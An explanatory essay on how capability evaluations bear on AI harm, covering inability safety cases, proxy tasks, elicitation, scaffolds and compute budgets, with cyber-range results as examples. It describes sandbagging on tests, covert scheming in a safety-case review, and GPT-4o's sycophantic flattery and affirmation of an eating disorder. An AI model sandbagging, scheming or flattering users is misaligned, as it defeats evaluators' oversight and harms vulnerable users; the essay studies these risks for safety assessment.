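# What capability evaluations can show about harm: ruling it out and establishing it

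## Why lacking a capability and having it support different conclusions

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests on the most advanced models, often before release. Many of the tests look for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies and regulators draw conclusions about safety from the results, and how strong those conclusions can be depends heavily on whether the model has the ability or lacks it.

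On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published results for three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with network access but no login credentials. Their single objective was to recover the scrambled password of an administrator account and so gain control of the research division's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

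Suppose the worry is that a criminal will use one of these models to steal a company's research. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the model can do a large part of the work, but not whether the theft is likely. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards and with nobody defending the network, and a real theft also depends on who can get access to the model and what they want. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

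GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would support a much stronger conclusion if they showed that the model cannot break into networks of this kind. It then could not carry out a theft that depends on breaking into one, whatever the criminal wants and however weak the safeguards. But AISI observed only that the model did not succeed in those attempts, with those tools and that budget.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

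*Capability* here means what a model can do when someone gives it a task with suitable tools and effort. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. *Propensity* is how likely a model is, in given circumstances, to do something it can do. In that paper's example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refrain. A capability score does not measure whether the model will refrain.

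Researchers have started to measure propensity separately from capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. None of the four is a willingness to do serious harm, so the finding supports only the distinction between capability and propensity. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. Capability evaluations also do not measure a system's effects on the world after deployment, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A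 Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, assign to a separate class of "impact evaluations".

A *harm pathway* is a specified sequence of steps that leads from an actor or a model to a defined harm. A capability is *necessary* for a pathway if nothing can complete the pathway without it. For instance, a software attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating these two skills, since an attack needs both.

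Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In two weeks it found 22 in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. When the researchers asked the model to exploit the flaws, it succeeded in two cases out of several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections, above all the sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage such flaws can do. An attacker using these exploits would still have to escape the sandbox.

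The two successes also expose a gap in the definition of capability. A model that succeeds twice in several hundred tries does not "usually" succeed, but an attacker who can pay for that many tries still gets an exploit. A capability claim used to draw conclusions about harm therefore has to state a budget and a success rate. For example, "writes at least one working Firefox exploit for $4,000" is specific enough to test, while "can write exploits" is not.

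### From capability to harm

If a capability is necessary for a harm along the stated pathway, the harm cannot occur that way without it. Showing that a model lacks the capability therefore rules out the harm along that pathway, even if we know nothing about criminals, safeguards or the model's tendencies. Showing that the model has the capability doesn't establish that the harm will occur, just as the presence of oxygen, which fire needs, doesn't establish that there will be a fire.

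Assessors rarely have certainty about either C or H, so the same reasoning needs a form in probabilities:

P(H) = P(C)·P(H|C) + P(not C)·P(H|not C)

This is the law of total probability, which divides the ways H can happen into cases where the model has the capability and cases where it does not.

- P(H) is the probability of the harm, in a stated setting and over a stated period.
- P(C) is the probability that the model has the capability. The model either has it or lacks it, so this number expresses the assessor's uncertainty, and P(not C) is simply 1 − P(C).
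- P(H|C) is the probability of the harm if the model has the capability. Intent, opportunity, safeguards and propensity all enter here.
- P(H|not C) is the probability of the harm if the model lacks the capability.

If the capability C is necessary for the harm H, then P(H|not C) is zero and P(H) = P(C)·P(H|C). Since P(H|C) cannot exceed 1, P(H) cannot exceed P(C). An assessor who is 98% confident that the model lacks the capability can therefore cap the probability of harm at 2% without estimating P(H|C). Once a test has shown that the model has the capability, P(C) is 1 and no longer limits P(H). P(H) then equals P(H|C), which might be one in a million or nine in ten.

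Showing C still raises the estimated probability of harm. If an assessor had put the probability of C at one in four and sees no reason to revise P(H|C), they must now multiply their estimate of the probability of harm by four. Haigh could therefore say in the same post that Zero Energy didn't prove much about real organisations and that those organisations should revisit their risk assessments.

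P(H|not C) can be zero only if H means harm that comes about through the model. Thieves stole commercial research long before language models existed, so if H is simply "someone steals the research", P(H|not C) is well above zero. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define AI systems as causing a catastrophe only if it would have been unlikely to occur without their direct involvement. Showing that a particular capability is necessary for the harm takes a separate argument, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a pattern for one in the cyber domain.

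A related mistake is to infer from the absence of harm that the capability is absent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and treated its cyber abilities as dangerous. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that P(H|C) was low for GPT-5.5 in the period after its launch, but it is very weak evidence against C. Epoch AI concluded, based on benchmarks and reports from companies that had used Mythos Preview, that the capabilities were more than hype.

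Developers can set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The threshold for "acceptably" can be a number. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over the period of deployment. An *inability argument* is that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm, which lowers P(C). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts this with two arguments that lower P(H|C). A control argument relies on measures that stop a capable system from using its ability harmfully, and a trustworthiness argument relies on a capable system not to use its ability that way. Clymer and colleagues compare the three arguments to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond, which are that he is an infant, he is in jail, or he does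 not steal.

A model that is incapable of causing a harm needs no safeguards against it. An inability argument, if it succeeds, therefore holds even for a model that anyone can download and modify. This made such arguments attractive while models were weak, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were then relying primarily on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a case of this kind, in which the developer divides the claim of inability into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the system crosses none of them, but it did not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

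When a model passes a test like Zero Energy, evaluators can no longer rule out harm by arguing that it lacks the capability tested. They must then estimate P(H|C), the probability of harm given the capability, which no single test measures. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, shows part of the difficulty. Testing only knowledge overstates the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to give them, while testing only refusals understates it, because a model that refuses most requests may still give usable help on the few it answers. The framework reports these measurements separately because they are in different units and cannot be meaningfully added.

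### From test result to capability

One success proves that a model has a capability, because the claim is only that some way of running it, with some prompt, tools and budget, produces the performance. To show that the model lacks the capability, evaluators would have to rule out success for every way of running it that an attacker, or the model itself, might find, and no finite series of tests covers them all.

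Barnett and Thiergart (2024) base their account of evaluations on this difference in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a success establishes a lower bound on what a system can do, but that failures don't establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers have drawn out the system's best performance. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark. When Project Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold (the software and tools around it), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

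The 5% was a correct measurement of one set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the general point that if a claim about a model's capabilities leaves out the elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort testers used to bring out performance), it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

AISI's wording reflects this difference. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and concludes that it is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already has access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control technology. AISI did not infer that the model was bad at attacking such technology, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. Its performance on the ranges was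 also still improving when it reached the limit on computing effort.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the checkpoint was different, this does not prove that the first version had the ability, but it does show that a negative finding can quickly become outdated while a developer keeps working on a model. AISI also described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

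How much a success shows depends on the test, however. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 reproduced known Firefox flaws at a high rate, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so they moved on to flaws that nobody had reported. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines, which made the start easier than AISI had intended. Success on a test also may not carry over to real conditions. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score of 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on further questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from the set. So a success puts P(C) at 1 for the capability as tested, and the pathway may need more than that capability.

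Barnett and Thiergart arguably go too far in holding that a failed test does not on its own provide strong evidence that the capability is absent. A failed test does not prove absence, and the *Singapore Consensus* agrees that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. But evidence can be strong without being proof. Clymer and colleagues think capability evaluations can strongly support safety when a model falls so far short that it fails even easier versions of the dangerous task, and they give the early language model GPT-2 as a case where catastrophe is unlikely.

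Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, since people can't misuse an ability they can't bring out. They add that this is very hard to do in practice. Failing to find a dangerous capability is even less reassuring for a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that its testers never found, or might have underperformed on purpose.

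### The two asymmetries together

A model that lacks a capability cannot cause harm that requires it, while success on a test of that capability shows that the model has it.

| State of the model | What it takes to show it | What follows for harm along the pathway |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the necessary capability | Hard to prove: the model must fail under every way of running it that matters | The harm cannot happen: P(H) = 0 |
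| It has the necessary capability | Easy to prove: one sound success is enough | The harm remains open: P(H) may lie anywhere from 0 to 1 |

Social scientists who reconstruct the causes of single events use the term *hoop test* for a test that eliminates a hypothesis when the hypothesis fails it but does not confirm the hypothesis when it passes. The usual example is a murder suspect's whereabouts. A suspect who was abroad did not fire the shot, but being in town does not prove that a suspect did. Having a necessary capability is a hoop test for the hypothesis that a model will cause the harm. In a *smoking-gun test*, passing confirms a hypothesis but failing does not eliminate it. A capability evaluation is a smoking-gun test for the capability, since success shows that the model has it but failure does not show that the model lacks it. A detective can check a passport to establish that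 a suspect was abroad, but an evaluator cannot rule out the harm from a failed evaluation alone.

To rule out a disease, doctors likewise choose a test that rarely misses it. In a patient at low risk, a negative D-dimer blood test lets the doctor rule out a clot in the lung. Infection or recent surgery can also turn the test positive, so a positive result only leads to a scan. Doctors can trust the negative result because researchers have tried the test on many patients with clots confirmed by scans. Evaluators of AI models seldom have a group of models that certainly have the capability, so they usually can't count how often their test misses it. GPT-6 Astra's success shows that Zero Energy is solvable, so GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail an impossible test, but it is still unknown how often the same set-up would miss the ability in a model that has it.

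## Showing that the harm requires the capability

Suppose a test could prove beyond doubt that a model lacks some capability. The harm would still be possible if it could come about through the model in a way that doesn't need the capability. The term P(H|not C) stands for that possibility, and it raises the ceiling that the equation puts on the probability of harm:

P(H) ≤ P(C) + P(not C)·P(H|not C)

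The assessor who was 98% confident that the model lacks the capability could cap the probability of harm at 2% only because the harm required the capability. If the harm has a 5% chance of happening without the capability, the cap rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%. Better tests could lower that to 5% but no further. So besides testing for the capability, a developer needs to argue that the harm requires it.

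### The premises of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments a standard structure. It begins with a *red team*, a group of people who think and act like adversaries. They imagine the model without any restrictions, as if anyone could download it, and list ways its users or the model itself could cause the unacceptable outcome. For each strategy, they design a *proxy task*, a safe, testable task that stands in for the dangerous one, because it would be irresponsible to test a model by, for example, asking it to build a bioweapon.

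In one of their examples, the feared outcome is a model that acquires destructive power on its own. The model's strategy is to earn money and copy itself across the internet. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In another example, a terrorist asks a chatbot for a bioweapon "cookbook", and the proxy task is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development.

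The developer then has to establish five claims:

1. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out the strategies.
2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, for example on human demonstrations of the task.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
4. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use.
5. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the model at finding strategies.

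The argument that the harm requires the capability rests on the claims about proxy tasks and about the red team, which would justify setting P(H|not C) near zero. The two claims about fine-tuning concern P(C).

The argument includes a claim of continued inability because models change after release. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that keeps learning while people use it. At first it cannot develop a biological weapon, but from hundreds of conversations with biology professors it infers the steps it was missing. A developer can watch for such changes and withdraw the model, but only if the weights (the numbers that make up the model) are secure. Otherwise the developer has to leave a margin of safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a margin that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with over 10% of the original computing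 effort. Once improvements have used up this margin, the developer must write a new case.

Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as potentially strong evidence, but they expect it to stop working as models improve. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

### From a claim about cyber risk to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, develops this structure for cyberattacks. Each claim rests on the more specific one below it, until the developer reaches a claim that test results can support.

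| Level | Claim | What has to be true for the step to work |
|---|---|---|
| Overall cyber risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed | The claims below cover both conventional and novel attacks |
| Risk model | The model cannot help a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure | The developer has identified the easiest ways to do serious harm |
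| Proxy tasks | With the model, the non-expert does not reach the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | The tasks and score thresholds reflect real attacks |
| Evaluation | In each test set-up, performance stays below the threshold | The testers have brought out the model's full performance |

A *risk model* in the template is a harm pathway made up of an actor (here the technical non-expert), a harm vector (finding and exploiting flaws) and a target (critical national infrastructure). *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the AI model than without it. The AI model fails the safety case if it gives the actor enough uplift to perform like someone in the next tier of skill.

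Actors range from novices to well-resourced states, vectors include targeted phishing and malware, and targets range from soft to hardened. Developers can't test every combination, so the template has them start with the easiest. If the model can't help with the least sophisticated attacks that would do serious harm, it probably can't help with harder ones either.

This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that the same tasks are hard for models as for people. It also measures uplift only in skill. A model that cannot turn a novice into an apprentice might still let an expert launch many more attacks. Goemans and colleagues' template leaves larger-scale and more frequent attacks to further research.

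The proxy tasks are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to recover a hidden string of characters. Separate sets test finding flaws and exploiting them. To set the thresholds, evaluators should ideally measure how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. They can then test the model working alone, working with hints from an evaluator, or helping human participants. The automated tests matter even when the concern is human misuse, because a skilled attacker could use the model to build an agent that can do more than the attacker could by using the model as a chatbot.

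Nobody can design a proxy for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer monitors the model after release, promises to revise the safety case if something new turns up, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This part of the template is no longer an inability argument, because it relies on the developer noticing and reacting in time rather than on the model being unable to carry out such attacks. Goemans and colleagues warn that this could fail because the harm could arrive faster than the response, or because developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

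### Does failing the proxy mean failing the real task?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states that failure at a proxy task counts as evidence of safety only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. The cyber template defines a proxy task more loosely, as one on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability, but it also requires that failure to reach the threshold make the risk model "of no concern". Correlation does not guarantee that. If nine in ten models capable of the real attack would pass the proxy, the correlation could be high, but one capable model in ten would fail the proxy and be wrongly treated as safe.

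A proxy that is easier than the real task helps, because a model capable of the real task is more likely to pass the proxy. But the real task must also require the ability that the proxy tests. Opening a Mechanical Turk account is much easier than surviving on the internet, but a model that earned money another way would not need one. The bioweapon questions come closer to meeting this condition if they are basic enough, since it is hard to see how a chatbot could write a usable recipe without being able to answer them.

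The proxy task may also be faulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 benchmark tasks for AI agents that no agent had honestly passed. Such a task may demand an ability that current agents lack, or it may be brittle or badly specified, and the pass rate is zero either way. If the flag in a hacking challenge is unreachable, every model fails, including one that could break into a power station. A developer who wants to release a model has little reason to look for such faults. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could even lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly, and they suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

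*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a proxy is to the real task. Researchers would first have to show that the proxy predicts performance on tasks within a set range of similarity, and only then extend the findings to more distant, dangerous ones. The suggested threshold is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on tasks not used to fit the prediction. This would improve on relying on expert opinion alone, but it could leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a weak basis for saying that a model that failed the proxy could not do the real task.

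Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that relying on proxy measures weakens the deductive basis of a safety case and moves it towards statistical inference. The step from "the model cannot do the proxy task" to "the model cannot do the harm" becomes an estimate with an error rate. An assessor can count that error in either term of the equation, but should not leave it out of both. If C is the dangerous ability itself, a misleading proxy leaves P(C) higher than the test suggests. If C is the skill that the proxy measures, the error belongs in P(H|not C).

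### Is the list of pathways complete?

Even perfect proxies cover only the strategies on the list. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the list, because it only has to include strategies that malicious actors could find. That is still hard when the actor may be a state. Goemans and colleagues add that governments sometimes keep attack methods secret, so a developer may need a government's help even to learn which pathways exist.

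A model acting on its own is a harder case, since it may notice ways of causing harm that no human has considered. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model's ability to plan, reasoning that a poor planner is unlikely to think of something the red team missed. This is reasonable for weak models, but the developer then also has to prove that the model plans poorly.

The smaller the risk a developer claims, the more complete the list must be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A single overlooked pathway with an annual probability of one in a million would exceed that limit tenfold. It is hard to see how experts could be so sure of having missed no such pathway. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold instead, because they think nobody can yet evaluate quantitative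 ones reliably. This still leaves open how complete the list must be, and they describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

### The gap between a warning sign and the danger

Developers also want to know about models they haven't trained yet. According to *Declare and Justify*, they commonly choose a *precursor capability*, something a model should be able to do before it can do the dangerous thing, and plan to stop or add precautions when a model shows it. This works only if the precursor comes first and the gap before the dangerous capability, in both time and training compute, is wide enough for the developer to test and react.

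Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that developers generally cannot rigorously justify assuming that one ability will appear before another, or predict the size of the gap. The same underlying improvement might produce both abilities at once.

If a dangerous ability requires a precursor that today's model lacks, today's model is not dangerous in that way. But the next version could gain both abilities at once, so a necessary precursor does not guarantee a warning. How often developers test matters as much as how the abilities develop. If the dangerous ability follows its precursor after a 50% increase in training compute, a developer who tests only each time compute doubles can miss the warning.

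Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, also covers its immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that nothing measurable marks when the case expires. They also point out that DeepMind will spend those months building some of the abilities that the case says are missing. Planning and understanding what other people think make a model more useful, but would also make it better at deception.

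### Where necessity fails

The Gemini case aims to show that the model cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It claims that to do so, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one rules out this harm.

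Barrett and colleagues concluded that the need for such stealth was "not established". Google DeepMind had argued from the example of human employees, saying that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled of them from sabotaging or taking over a company. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had got past ordinary oversight without stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the damage came through a privileged system whose normal checks had failed.

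Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, and if the claim concerns only scheming, which is covert by definition, some stealth is necessary. But the claim in the diagram of Google DeepMind's argument is broader. It is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, and the CrowdStrike case counts heavily against that. A model with permission to release updates would need to get only one bad change accepted, and catching it afterwards would not undo the damage.

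The necessary capability may also come from outside the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws in Firefox than at exploiting them, but an attacker could pair it with a person or another model that writes exploits well. The attack could then go ahead even if Claude could not write exploits itself. The Gemini evaluations tested the language model, which is one of eleven components in the reviewers' sketch of a deployed system. The others include its memory, its tools and the software that assembles its instructions, and these can supply situational awareness that the model does not show on its own. Clymer and colleagues therefore have developers assess each subsystem alone and then look for harm that arises when subsystems interact. This is feasible when the developer controls the system, but much less so when users can connect the model to anything they like.

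Some harms come from a lack of capability. If a company relies on a model to write code for a hospital or a power grid, a less competent model is more likely to cause an accident. P(H|not C) is then higher than P(H|C), so a failed test should raise the assessor's estimate of harm. Barrett and colleagues note that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm, and that it was unclear whether Google DeepMind meant its case to cover mistakes.

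Harm can also come from ordinary behaviour that any chatbot is capable of. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

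OpenAI's checks for severe risk test for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or creating bioweapons. GPT-4o could have failed all of these tests, even under perfect conditions, and still have flattered its users. Flattery takes fluent language, which is what people use a chatbot for, so OpenAI could not have ruled it out by showing that the model lacked a capability. The update changed the model's propensity to flatter. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together caused this by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

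OpenAI's behavioural tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update. It responded afterwards by adding one and letting behavioural problems block a launch. Neither account measures how many people the update harmed, so the episode is not evidence of a catastrophe. But it does show that a safety problem can be serious enough for a developer to withdraw a release even when no dangerous capability is involved.

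### What a narrower claim costs

A defender of inability arguments can correctly reply that they only covered the pathways they name. *Safety cases for frontier AI* requires every safety case to state the scope and assumptions under which it holds. The sycophancy episode does not refute a claim that GPT-4o could not help anyone build a bioweapon.

But the reply removes much of the argument's appeal. An inability argument lets an assessor ignore intent, safeguards and the model's tendencies. Once the argument covers only a list of pathways, the assessor can ignore these only for the pathways on the list. To justify releasing the model, the developer still needs other evidence about everything else, such as tests of behaviour or monitoring.

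A narrow claim is also easy to overstate. In the text of the Gemini case, the model is "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but in the diagram it "could not" cause severe harm. Someone who reads only the diagram would draw a conclusion that the evidence was not meant to support. And if developers choose the pathways themselves, they can describe any harm that occurs as out of scope. Outside experts should therefore review the list of pathways before the tests begin, as well as the results.

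AISI co-wrote the cyber template and describes similar limits in its commentary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. It considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, though a full safety case would also have to cover such things as the developer's safety culture. AISI is less confident in the argument when test results are close to the threshold for danger, because small errors in the proxies or the threshold then matter more. For more capable systems, developers will have to argue from safeguards, but AISI expects those arguments to still rely on some claims of inability. For instance, a developer who says that its safeguards prevent misuse must still show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

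## Eliciting the capability, and how a test can miss it

For an inability argument to work, P(C) has to be close to zero. A failed test brings it there only if the model would also have failed under better conditions, and the evaluators choose the conditions. Before they can treat a failure as inability, they have to make at least five choices well:

- Which prompts to use. Wording and worked examples change how well a model does, and a refusal can look like a failure. Evaluators often test a *helpful-only* model, a version whose training teaches it to comply with any request.
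- Which scaffold and tools to provide. A model that can only write text cannot break into a server, however much it knows about servers.
- How many attempts to allow, and whether the model learns that an answer was wrong.
- How much computing effort to pay for. Evaluators usually count this in *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
- Whether to fine-tune the model on the task, which can bring out abilities that prompts do not.

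A test can fall far short of what the model can do without containing any single large mistake, because small losses from each choice of setting compound. *Frontier Lag* calculates that if each of nine such settings preserves 95% of the model's performance and the losses are independent, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. Independence is a simplification, because a good choice in one setting can make up for a bad one in another.

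### Bounding what people could do and what the model might do

How hard evaluators should try to elicit a capability depends on whom they are trying to match. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer, Redwood Research) separates two purposes. *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in real use unlocks dangerous behaviour. For instance, a model might recognise a hacking test and do badly on it, then hack competently on a real server.

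For either purpose, the evaluators need a substitute that is at least as dangerous as what it replaces. A red team can stand in for the human users if it has at least as much labour and skill as they do, and if the deployment is *stationary*, meaning that the model and its surroundings stay as they were during the test.

The evaluators substitute a version of the model itself, and the premises depend on how they produce it. If they prompt a helpful-only model, they first need an adequate list of the ways it might underperform. Clymer lists sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and imitation of people. For example, a model asked to fool a detector might write what a person would write instead of working out what would succeed. The evaluators then have to show that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours and that any that remain are unlikely. An aversion to harm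 would probably show up throughout that training, so the training can remove it. Sandbagging is harder to remove because a model could sandbag only on the few tests that matter most.

Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task relies on different assumptions. A model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training tasks, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must remove the behaviour.

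Many evaluations need both kinds of elicitation. A red team may write better prompts than any criminal could, but if the model is sandbagging, the result still does not put an upper bound on what the model might do in real use.

### Too little effort

The simplest way to underestimate a model is to put too little work into the test. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much difference the scaffold can make. GAIA's questions, written for general assistants, require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models the same 139 questions and planned three attempts at each question with each of three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a plain loop. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third makes the model write a complete plan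 before it uses any tools.

The largest gap was 28 percentage points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures leave out attempts that hit a software fault on the provider's side. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct also came with a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may be due to the tools. That is a serious flaw in a comparison of ways to organise an agent, but it matters less for elicitation, because evaluators choose the tools too. An evaluator who had run only ReAct would have reported 56% and would not have known from the result that 84% was possible.

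Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the three Anthropic models on the easier questions, where scores varied across scaffolds by 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the most capable. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 was less sensitive to the scaffold, varying by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. No scaffold was best for every model. With the scaffold that plans first, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86% on the harder questions, the highest of any model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier ones.

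A more specialised scaffold does not always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared METR's default scaffolds with two commercial coding tools. It measured *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Neither tool outperformed METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. According to Starace, METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in earlier work, so there may have been less left to gain.

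The computing budget can matter as much as the scaffold. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI gave six models far more tokens than most published tests allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier steps with a summary. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct.

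| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
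| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means one or two more problems solved.

For hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's existing results. They counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models that had attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Scores that were still rising are therefore only lower bounds.

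A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit, but it can also mislead. On HealthBench, extra tokens in one long run added almost nothing. But splitting the same total among ten separate runs and counting the best raised the average chance of reaching a set mark on a question from 50% to 78%. Counting the best of ten is reasonable if an attacker can tell which answer works. A hacker can run ten exploits and see which one succeeds, but someone with ten suggested laboratory procedures would have to try each one at the bench.

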